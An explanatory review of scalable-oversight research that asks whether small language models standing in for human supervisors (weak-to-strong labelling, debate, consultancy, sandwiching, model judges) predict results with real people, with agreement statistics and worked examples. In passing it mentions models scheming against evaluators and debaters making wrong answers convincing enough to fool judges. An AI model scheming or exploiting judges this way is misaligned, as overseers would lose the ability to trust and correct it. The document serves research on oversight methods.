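# Testing whether small-model proxy results predict outcomes with human supervisors

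## Why small models stand in for people in oversight experiments

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. In many of its experiments, researchers use a small or deliberately limited language model as a proxy for the human supervisor and test which techniques lead to good results. The value of such an experiment depends on whether techniques that help the proxy would also help a person.

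Developers train today's chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. This works as long as the people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), called people in that position "weak supervisors". A weak supervisor is a person or model whose labels or verdicts guide a more capable model.

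A few groups have studied oversight with real people, but it is slow. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested whether hearing two opposing experts helps someone answer questions about a story they have not read. They ran pilots in the fall of 2022, recruited 19 people at New York University and collected data from February to August 2023. They devised one comparison condition only in June, so it did not run alongside the others from the start. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after a training and test phase, and used more than a thousand hours of their time.

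Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They tested six procedures across nine tasks with four different judge models, which took about five million model calls. They say they left people out to "reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed".

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI built the set-up that made small supervisors popular. They wanted to know what happens when a person trains a superhuman model. No such model existed, so they had a small model train a large one. The experiment has three steps.

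1. **The weak supervisor.** The researchers take a small pretrained model, meaning one that has learned from a large body of text but not yet for any particular task, and finetune it (train it further) on correct answers to the task. The small model then labels a fresh set of examples, and gets some of them wrong.
2. **The strong student.** They finetune a much larger model on those labels, errors included.
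3. **The strong ceiling.** They finetune the same large model separately on correct labels. Its score estimates what the model could do under a perfect supervisor.

The main result is a ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The gap is 20 points and the student has closed 12 of them, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. PGR is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor, negative when it does worse, and 1 when it matches the ceiling model, which means the supervisor's mistakes haven't lowered its accuracy. PGR also depends on the size of the gap, so the same 12-point gain would give a PGR of only 0.4 if the ceiling model scored 90%.

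Training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so perfect training would yield an exact copy of the supervisor and a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better because a large pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge. They reasoned that the labels would then only have to indicate which task to do, not teach it. GPT-4 finetuned on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, its much weaker predecessor, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. On the preference data used for ChatGPT, the figure was typically closer to a tenth. Extra techniques raised PGR in some settings but not in others.

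Burns and colleagues wrote that the set-up is convenient because it works with any pair of models and any task that has correct answers, and because it "does not require working with humans, so feedback loops are fast". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives an example of this speed. It describes nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 searching for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on that work, chose models so small that each finetuning run took under two hours, so scores came back faster than they could in any experiment that had to recruit people. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

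Anthropic states the premise openly: "the weak model stands in for humans". Its follow-up gives some reason for caution. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the best-performing ideas to the larger model Claude Sonnet 4 and its production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they elicited the larger model's judgments poorly, and they tried only one idea, so the evidence is limited. Still, the method failed to carry over from one set of models and data to another, even before any human supervisor was involved.

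### Labellers and judges

The supervisor in this set-up is a labeller. It only labels examples, and never sees the student's output or gets help from the student. In other experiments the supervisor is a judge, who reads what stronger models write about a question and then gives a verdict. Those experiments usually measure the accuracy of the verdict, and don't require training a student.

Techniques for judges are meant to improve the supervision, while techniques for labellers leave the supervision unchanged and are meant to produce a student that generalizes beyond it. Burns and colleagues regarded the two approaches as complementary and used "scalable oversight" only for the judge's side; *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses the term for both. The roles also overlap, because a judge's verdicts can serve as training labels. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization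 with scalable oversight*, a companion post to the OpenAI paper, treats small-model labels as a temporary measure and supervision by people as the eventual goal.

A model that is a good proxy for a human labeller may not be a good proxy for a human judge. A labeller's replacement has to make the kinds of mistakes a person would make, or at least mistakes that have the same effect on the student. To replace a judge, a model has to react to arguments roughly as a person would, which includes falling for the same tricks and noticing the same gaps.

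Two procedures for judges recur throughout this literature. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the first, **debate**, in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge chooses between them. Exposing the other side's false claims helps a debater win, so debate should favor the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debate lasts three rounds. The debaters write their arguments simultaneously in each round, building on the transcript of earlier rounds, and the judge picks an answer at the end.

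In **consultancy**, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The experimenters assign the correct answer half the time, so the judge learns nothing from which answer the consultant defends. A judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%, the same as chance. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, because training will reward a model for sounding right if reviewers cannot tell true answers from plausible ones.

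Consultancy is therefore probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues conceded. They also ran open consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer to defend, and direct question-answering, where the judge gets no help. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how overseers go wrong, notes later criticism of the assigned-answer version as a benchmark. An advantage of the single-adviser format is that it resembles ordinary use, since someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer has one adviser and hears no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes this point in explaining why it keeps to that setting.

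The judge must also be weaker than the models it judges, and experimenters arrange this in more than one way. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only short quotations that the debaters chose and software checked against the original. The model judges were otherwise as capable as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues added tasks in areas such as mathematics and logic where nothing is hidden from the judge, and used less capable models as judges. The "small model" in an oversight experiment is therefore sometimes a large model without access to a document. A person who has not read a story is in much the same position as a model that has not been shown it. It is harder to say whether a person who cannot follow a proof resembles a small model that cannot follow it.

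### Sandwiching, with and without people

If supervisors cannot check a model's answers, there must be another way to find out whether their oversight worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested using a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model, and the more capable group marks the result. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

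*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the suggestion into a protocol. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. Experts evaluate the results only after the non-experts are satisfied and have stopped. The researchers then revise the technique and start again. In the paper's example, people with no clinical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice, and they may not consult a clinician or the medical literature.

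Their own trial was simpler: it used known correct answers instead of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, people working alone averaged 57%, the best model-only result was 66%, and people working with the model averaged 75%. On questions about a 5,000-word story, with a five-minute limit, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Existing estimates for experts were 90% on MMLU and about 94% on the story questions.

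The results come from eight people. Bowman and colleagues had hired ten but excluded one from each task for doing too well unaided, with scores of 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. The exclusions follow from the design, which requires participants who need the model's help, but the researchers acknowledged that they also make it harder to see cases where assistance fails to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer of a superhuman system would.

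Samuel Bowman, who led this trial, proposed a shortcut called artificial sandwiching the same year, which replaces the non-expert with a language model too constrained to solve the task alone. He pointed out that setting up an experiment with human annotators usually takes several weeks. Each question can take a person tens of minutes, and a promising procedure may need many revisions before it is ready to measure. With a model, researchers could try a new variant in hours. They could also use a slightly wider range of tasks, because any task that some weakened model can't solve alone would work. His examples included a small chatbot judging debates on exam questions, and a model that can read only short texts cross-examining one that can read long ones.

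He was also unsure how much such experiments would help. Researchers would get no practice in working with people, and no experience of the particular ways in which a person's aims differ from a language model's behavior. His chief worry was that if the supervisor is just a smaller copy of the model it supervises, the two may differ only in ability, and not in aims. The smaller model's best policy would then be simply to ask the larger one and accept the answer, so the experiment would reward deference and researchers would learn very little about oversight.

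Experimenters can add a conflict by hand. Debate includes one automatically, because one debater has instructions to defend a wrong answer, but this covers only procedures with a built-in adversary. One reader of the proposal also objected that much of the difficulty of supervising a capable assistant is communicating what the person wants, which a judge choosing between two given answers never has to do. The reader suggested giving the small model a goal of its own, hidden from the large one. Bowman was mainly interested in piloting techniques that researchers could later adapt to people, and experiments with people remained his priority.

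His worry applies somewhat differently to labellers. In the OpenAI set-up, the weak supervisor has no one to defer to, so it cannot use the trivial policy. There is also no conflict of aims, because although the student may copy the supervisor's errors, nothing in the design makes it try to mislead. *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, an online post comparing the two approaches, states this assumption explicitly. It proposes sandwiching tests for the case in which models are not scheming (secretly working against the people who evaluate them). Results from such tests are subject to that condition whether the supervisor is a human or a model.

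### The check that Burns and colleagues asked for

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their set-up and the problem they care about, both of which could make the results look better than they should. The first, which they called imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. Today's large models have had little chance to learn what mistakes a small model makes, so copying the supervisor may be a greater danger when the supervisor is human. The second is pretraining leakage. The large models' training text already contained human-level work on many of the test tasks, which may make those abilities easier to draw out than superhuman ones that don't appear in any text.

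As one next step, they proposed checking that results are "qualitatively similar" when, for example, "3rd grade humans" supervise the strongest available models. Adults can often supervise these tasks well, so using children of eight or nine restores the gap between supervisor and model. The labels would contain real human errors, so the test bears directly on whether models imitate such errors. It would do little about leakage, because the models would still have been trained on the same text.

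Kenton and colleagues similarly called for studies with human judges as a comparison. They suspected that the usual training of language models favors answering questions directly over weighing a debate, which would put their model judges at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to debate itself.

Neither request specifies how close the match has to be. "Qualitatively similar" could mean that students also outperform their human supervisors, that the same technique works best, or that the technique helps by about the same amount. A proxy could pass one of these tests and fail the others.

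## What the stand-in could predict, and how agreement is measured

Researchers could use a proxy experiment to predict five different things about people, and each prediction supports a different decision.

| Claim | What has to match | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Item agreement | The label or verdict on each question | Using the model's labels in place of a person's |
| Level agreement | The average score, such as accuracy or PGR | Forecasting how well people would do |
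| Sign agreement | Whether each method helps or harms | Deciding whether a method is worth using at all |
| Ranking agreement | The order of the methods, best to worst | Choosing between methods |
| Failure agreement | How a method breaks down, and at what point | Deciding how far to push a method |

If the proxy gave the same answer as a person to every question under every method, all their scores would match. If their scores matched under the baseline and every method, the signs and ranking would match too. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, five methods could rank in the same order for both kinds of supervisor even if all five helped the proxy and none helped people.

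Failure agreement is a separate matter because it concerns settings that the experiment may not have reached. In overoptimization, for example, developers train a model to raise a learned reward score, and the real quality of its answers may improve at first and then fall while the score keeps rising. A simulated annotator (a language model prompted to give the preference judgments a person would give) might rank training methods the same way people do early in training but still misjudge when quality starts to fall.

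### Same answers, different rankings

Unless item agreement is perfect, it is weak evidence that a model and people rank methods the same way. Suppose both judge 100 two-option questions with method X and another 100 with method Y. People get 52 right with X and 50 with Y. The model gives the same answers on all but four questions. It misses two that people got right with X and gets two right that people missed with Y. The model therefore scores 50 with X and 52 with Y, which reverses the ranking even though item agreement is 98%.

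The model can also match people's overall results while disagreeing with them on most individual questions. Suppose people get 60, 70 and 80 out of 100 questions right under three methods, and the model gets the same scores but never misses a question that people missed. The two then agree on only 20, 40 and 60 questions, or 40% overall, which is less than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. The levels, the differences between methods and the ranking still match exactly.

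Researchers rank the methods by their average results, so the model's errors cancel out in the comparison if they fall evenly across the methods. Even a few errors that favor one method can distort the ranking.

Suppose a model judge accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, whichever method produced them. For any method,

acceptance rate = 0.30 + (0.80 − 0.30) × share of good answers.

A method with 50% good answers scores 55%, and a method with 20% good answers scores 40%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between them is 15 points instead of 30, but the order is right. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study of rankings made by model judges, found that this kind of constancy is enough to recover the ranking when answers have two score levels, but not when they have three or more.

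Once answers can have a third score level, a judge can rank two methods in the wrong order even if it scores both by the same rule. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2 points, and the judge scores the 0s and 2s correctly but gives the 1s an average of 1.8. A method with half its answers at 0 and half at 2 deserves an average of 1.0 and receives 1.0. A method with 20% at 0 and 80% at 1 deserves 0.8 but receives 1.44, so the judge wrongly ranks it higher.

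The judge's error rates may also vary between methods. If a method with only 20% good answers made its bad answers so convincing that the judge accepted 70% of them, it would score 72% and overtake the better method. This is a realistic worry for debate and consultancy, since both depend on models trying to persuade the judge.

Wrong levels are easier to correct than wrong rankings. In the two-level example, a researcher who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate from a 55% acceptance rate that (0.55 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 50% of the answers are good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rates from a small set of answers labelled by both people and the model, then uses them to correct a much larger set labelled only by the model. A version that lets the error rates vary with the judge's confidence still needs some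 human labels, but its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative tested.

### From model supervisors to people

The argument from a proxy experiment to people has three premises:

1. The method helps model supervisors.
2. People share the features of those models that made the method help.
3. Nothing else about people matters to the effect.

If all three premises are true, the method helps people. The proxy experiment tests only premise 1. Repeating it with more models and tasks either strengthens that premise or shows that it holds in fewer cases than it seemed to, as when one of the Claude agents' best ideas made almost no difference in Anthropic's production training.

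Testing premise 2 requires an explanation of why the method worked. For example, if debate helps a judge who has not read a story because the debaters quote passages the judge would otherwise never see, then letting the judge read the whole story should remove most of the benefit. Researchers can check that with models alone. They then have to show that human judges would not have seen those passages either, which is easy. Showing that the explanation also applies to people would be harder if debate worked because the judge tends to notice when a debater dodges a question. Item-by-item comparisons of people and models help somewhat here, since supervisors who make the same mistakes may make them for the same reasons.

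Premise 3 is the hardest to test because it rules out an open-ended list of differences between models and people. People get tired, remember earlier questions and sometimes already know the topic. An experiment with models that lack these traits cannot show that the traits don't matter, so the direct test is to try the method with people.

A matched experiment runs the same methods, tasks and outcome measure with both kinds of supervisor, so it tests the conclusion itself. If a method helps the models but not the people, premise 2 or premise 3 is false, though the result alone doesn't show which. If it helps both, the prediction was right, but the method could have helped people for a different reason, in which case the prediction might fail on another task.

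Predicting how methods rank requires slightly different assumptions. If some human trait reduced every method's benefit by three points, the order would stay the same, but several methods might go from helping to hurting. If tiredness made long debates less useful but didn't affect short ones, the order could change too.

### Four measures of agreement

Researchers who have results from both kinds of supervisor usually compare method effects, meaning the gain or loss that each method brings over a baseline with the same supervisor. Four measures are useful:

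- Spearman's rho compares ranks. With *n* methods and no ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.
- Kendall's tau compares pairs of methods. If *P* pairs are in the same order on both lists and *Q* pairs are in opposite orders, tau = (P − Q) / (P + Q), again assuming no ties.
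- Sign agreement is the share of methods that help both kinds of supervisor or harm both.
- Regret is what people lose if they adopt the proxy's favorite method: the gain from the method that is best for people, minus the gain people get from the favorite.

The following figures are invented. They give the gain over baseline, in percentage points, for five methods.

| Method | Gain with model supervisors | Gain with people | Rank with models | Rank with people |
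|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | +2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | +6 | +5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | +3 | +3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | +1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| E | −2 | −3 | 5 | 5 |

The rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Of the ten pairs of methods, only A–B and A–C are in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. The signs agree for four of the five methods, all except D. A ranks first with the models and gains people 2 points, while B would have gained them 5, so regret is 3 points.

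Someone who trusted the models here would lose more than half of the available benefit, even though a rho of 0.70 is fairly high. Rho and tau give the same weight to mistakes at the bottom of the list as at the top. If people had ranked the methods A, B, D, E, C, rho and tau would be unchanged, but regret would be zero. A research team that only wants to know which method to adopt should look at regret first.

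Chance could also easily produce this result. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those have a rho of at least 0.70 with any given ranking, so a proxy with no predictive value would do this well about 12% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only when rho is at least 0.90. With only three methods, even a perfect match happens by chance one time in six.

The sign result is even weaker. Models gained from four methods and people from three. Randomly shuffling the human results would make the signs agree for four methods 40% of the time.

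Signs also depend heavily on the baseline. If the measured human baseline were 2 points too high, correcting it would add 2 points to every human gain, and all five signs would agree. Rho, tau and regret would stay the same, because the correction shifts every method's gain equally.

### The noise ceiling

Human results would differ somewhat if researchers ran the same study again with new participants and questions. This limits how well any proxy can appear to match them. The limit is called the noise ceiling, and it depends on reliability: the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences and not measurement error. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line,

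observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other).

If the human results have a reliability of 0.6 and the model results 0.9, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only about 0.73 (√(0.6 × 0.9)). An observed correlation of 0.65 would then suggest a true one of about 0.88. Noise also lowers rho and tau, but this formula doesn't apply to them.

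*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) works out the highest correlation with human ratings that a perfect, noise-free predictor could reach when items have different numbers of ratings. The paper tests the method on speech-quality ratings, among other data. A model that predicts these ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with people, close to the ceiling of 0.95. For recordings with bursts of distortion, its correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Noise in the ratings explains why the ceiling was below 1, and the model's own errors explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.39.

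Collecting more ratings per item raises the ceiling on agreement. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives the ceiling as √(V / (V + R/n)), where *V* is the variance in true quality between items, *R* is the average variance between raters of the same item and *n* is the number of ratings per item. If *R* is twice *V*, the ceiling is 0.77 with three ratings per item and 0.95 with eighteen. Raising reliability, which is the square of the ceiling, from 0.6 to 0.9 takes six times as many ratings.

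Oversight research needs reliable estimates of method effects. These estimates can be very uncertain even when people agree closely about individual answers, because a method effect is a difference between two noisy scores. Suppose judges are right about 70% of the time and give 100 verdicts under each of two methods, each on a separate question. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 6.5 points, so the 3-point regret in the example could easily be noise. To make a 3-point difference twice as large as its standard error, the researchers would need nearly 1,900 verdicts per method. Designs that reuse the same questions can lower that number, but it helps explain why experiments with people rarely settle close comparisons.

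The ceiling is an estimate, and Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Few studies that use methods as the items will have more than a handful. A researcher can therefore use the formula to see how much noise could matter, but probably not to recover the true correlation with any precision.

### Easy comparisons inflate a correlation

Researchers in machine translation and text summarization have worked on a similar problem since at least the early 2000s. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, these researchers use automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score a text, to compare systems, and they check the metrics against human ratings. A metric corresponds to a proxy, and a translation system to a method.

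Measured agreement can depend heavily on which systems are compared. If two methods are added to the five above, one that ruins most answers and loses 20 points with both kinds of supervisor, and one that gives away the answer and gains 20 with both, rho rises from 0.70 to 0.89, tau from 0.60 to 0.81, and the Pearson correlation from 0.81 to 0.98. These scores rise even though the models still wrongly rank A above B and C.

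Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same effect in data from a 2019 translation competition. Among 22 English–German systems, the metric YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original text, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. When they removed two outliers, the correlation fell to −0.01. The correlation for BLEU, the most widely used metric, which counts word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, fell from 0.97 to 0.81. Outliers can also hide agreement. For Gujarati–English, YiSi-2 and most of the other metrics scored one poor system too highly, and removing that system raised YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82.

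They also found that correlations over a few similar systems are very unstable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. An experiment that compares four or five oversight methods would have about as few data points.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested how well metrics agree with human rankings when two systems have similar scores, which is the comparison researchers need to make. Summarization papers typically reported an improvement of about 0.5 points on ROUGE, a metric that counts words shared with a reference summary. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE had a tau of 0.45 with human rankings on one dataset and 0.73 on another. For pairs within half a point of each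 other, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.0. On the first dataset, the tau for BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

Part of this drop may be noise in the human ratings. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly resampled the human-judged documents, the human rankings agreed with one another only up to a tau of about 0.80 to 0.85. They also warned that few pairs were close enough to include. Still, their best estimates suggest that a high overall correlation is weak evidence about close pairs.

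The problem remains now that language models do the rating. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search evaluation, notes that adding more varied systems can raise a correlation even if the model judge cannot separate the best ones. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators that compare every system with a single reference system rank well only within certain ranges of capability, even when their overall correlation is high. In oversight research, a weak baseline such as consultancy could inflate the correlation in the same way. If people and models both do badly with it, including it in the ranking adds several pairs that are easy to order.

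*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger collection and a simpler measure, the share of pairs of translation systems for which a metric and human raters agree on which system is better. Without ties, tau is twice this share minus one, so 80% agreement is a tau of 0.60. Over 3,344 pairs, the best metric, COMET, agreed with people 83.4% of the time and BLEU 74.6%. For the 1,717 pairs where the human ratings showed a statistically significant difference, the figures were 96.5% and 88.2%. Many of the apparent errors were therefore on pairs that people could not reliably separate either.

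Selection may have inflated BLEU's agreement with human raters in their data. At Microsoft, where the team worked, developers used BLEU to decide which new systems to send to human raters. In 161 comparisons between Microsoft systems, BLEU agreed with people 99.4% of the time, more often than any other metric. In 246 comparisons with other companies' systems, it agreed 90.7% of the time, while COMET reached 98.4%. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that BLEU did so well in the first group because developers had already discarded the systems it scored badly, including some that people would have preferred. They call the evidence indirect because the remaining systems may just have been easy to tell apart.

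Oversight researchers would create the same bias if they piloted many methods on models and tested only the most successful ones with people. They would learn how often the selected methods work with people, but no measure of agreement calculated from those methods alone could show how often a rejected method would have helped.

Agreement can also fade once developers optimize for the proxy. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes this for search systems. Researchers confirm that a model judge agrees with people on existing systems, and developers then build the judge's signals into new ones. The new systems improve by human standards at first, but the original check did not cover systems built around the judge. This concern seems relevant to automated searches such as Anthropic's, in which agents tried many training methods against one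 score.

### How well model judges match people

Most general studies of model judges keep the texts fixed and change only who rates them. In an oversight experiment, the supervisor also affects what happens next. For example, a judge's questions change a consultant's replies, and a labeller's mistakes change what the student learns. Rating studies are therefore only partial evidence about proxies. They bear mainly on premise 2, because they show whether models and people respond to the same things.

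In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured item and ranking agreement on the same data. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Five models judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers used the verdicts to rank nine chatbots. They measured item agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

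| Judge model | Kappa with human votes | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The top two judges reproduced the human ranking almost exactly despite low agreement on individual votes. This is a real but less extreme example of the constructed case in which supervisors disagree on most questions but rank the methods identically. The kappas are low partly because of noise, since each comparison had only a single user's vote. But Han and Kim had predicted before the study that the median tau would exceed 0.8, and it was 0.67, so a researcher cannot count on good rankings when item agreement is poor.

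The ranking errors were also partly systematic. Human voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine, for example, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth. These two larger models matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they did not test this. GPT-6 Luna may have done poorly because it ran with reasoning turned off.

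Other studies also separate the two kinds of agreement. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that a model's accuracy at picking the better of two outputs does not always match its usefulness for ranking systems. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argued in *JuStRank* that tests on individual responses miss factors that affect rankings, and they assessed judges by the rankings those judges produce.

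Without human data, a researcher might repeat the experiment with another company's model. Han and Kim tested how much this helps, using the 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes showed a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with people on 22 pairs, but both were wrong about the same one, so comparing them did not reveal the error. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Accepting Luna's conclusions only when a second model agreed removed most of the mistakes, but left conclusions for just eight of the 23 pairs. A second model can help identify an unreliable judge, but agreement between models does not show that people would agree.

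Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes from up to five runs of one judge. On a benchmark designed to mislead judges, the smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made nearly the same mistakes each time. Mathur and colleagues found a similar weakness in the older translation metrics. For each of five metrics, the other four all shared more than half of its wrong decisions.

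Agreement between model judges and humans depends heavily on the task. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) had 54 models and three human experts mark answers against a reference answer. The average kappa among the experts was 0.80, and 27 of the models came close to that or exceeded it. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.907 between its model judge and human experts. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets and found that agreement varied widely with the model, the type of data and the quality being judged. Yang and colleagues used four datasets, and a different judge came first on three of them.

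The impressive result in *Judge's Verdict* comes from a task unlike oversight, because the markers could compare each response with a reference answer, which a weak supervisor doesn't have. The study also shows why correlation is not enough to establish level agreement. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts, but nine of those fell short on kappa. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues give the example of a judge that always marks 0.3 points too low, which could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Such a judge would be fine for ranking methods, but its scores would understate how well each one works.

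These figures also depend on which people the researchers ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One model judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings. As judges from the same model family increased in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

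Noise in the crowdworkers' ratings does not explain the gap. The crowdworkers agreed with one another well enough that their average coherence rating had a reliability of 0.83, and correcting the judge's correlation of 0.03 for coherence to account for noise leaves it at about 0.03. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as poorly as the judge's did. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that had summarized it, so they contained almost no information for ranking systems.

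Narayanan could not identify the cause. The two groups also followed different procedures, since the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. The result comes from a single dataset. Even so, a model that matches trained experts may poorly predict what happens when crowdworkers supervise.

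## Why a method may help one supervisor and not another

Before trusting a proxy experiment to predict which methods will work with people, researchers can check whether the methods rank in the same order when another small model supervises. If the best method for one small model works poorly for another, there is little reason to expect either model's results to identify the best method for people, who differ from both. This check needs no human participants, and the results so far are mixed.

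### Rankings across models and tasks

Burns and colleagues tried several ways of improving on plain finetuning, and a different one came out ahead in each of their three settings.

- **Language tasks: a confidence loss.** A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. This one adds a term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels.
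- **Chess puzzles: bootstrapping.** The small model labels examples for a somewhat larger one, which labels examples for a larger one still, until the chain reaches the student.
- **ChatGPT preference data: generative finetuning.** Before it sees any weak labels, the student practices predicting the text of the conversations and answers, without being told which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

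In early tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preference data. A plausible reason is that PGR in these two settings did not fall as the size gap between supervisor and student grew, so splitting the gap into smaller steps had little benefit. On chess, plain finetuning worked well when the two models were close in size and badly when they were far apart, so several small steps worked better than one big one.

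Those comparisons change the task and other things along with the supervisor, so they don't isolate the effect of changing supervisors. Comparing different models on the same group of tasks comes closer. On language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain finetuning when the student was small. Burns and colleagues also tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping once label accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

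EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models. A Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The team set aside four of the 25 datasets because every model scored almost perfectly on them. On the other 21, the Llama 3 model always beat its supervisor.

The basic effect therefore held up well, but attempts to improve on it mostly failed. The team tried two other loss functions, retraining the student on its own improved labels, and several ways of filtering or replacing labels using the student's internal activity. None gave a consistent gain, and only the confidence loss showed signs of one, beating plain finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Tests that also account for the size of each difference gave weaker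 evidence (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079), which suggests that the margins tended to be larger on the few datasets where the confidence loss did worse.

EleutherAI pointed out that the OpenAI results also show little benefit from the confidence loss at about this size, so the two studies are compatible. But this dependence on size is a problem for proxies, because a team that piloted on an 8-billion-parameter student could easily have dropped the method that worked best on language tasks with GPT-4.

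*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it changes only the supervisor and keeps the student, Qwen3-8B, fixed. It tests ways of choosing which weak labels to train on. The table gives the student's accuracy on competition mathematics problems, in percent.

| How the labels were chosen | 1.7B supervisor | 4B supervisor | 8B supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
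| Trust function | 26.6 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| At random | 26.0 | 27.2 | 26.8 |
| Supervisor's stated confidence | 25.9 | 27.1 | 26.5 |
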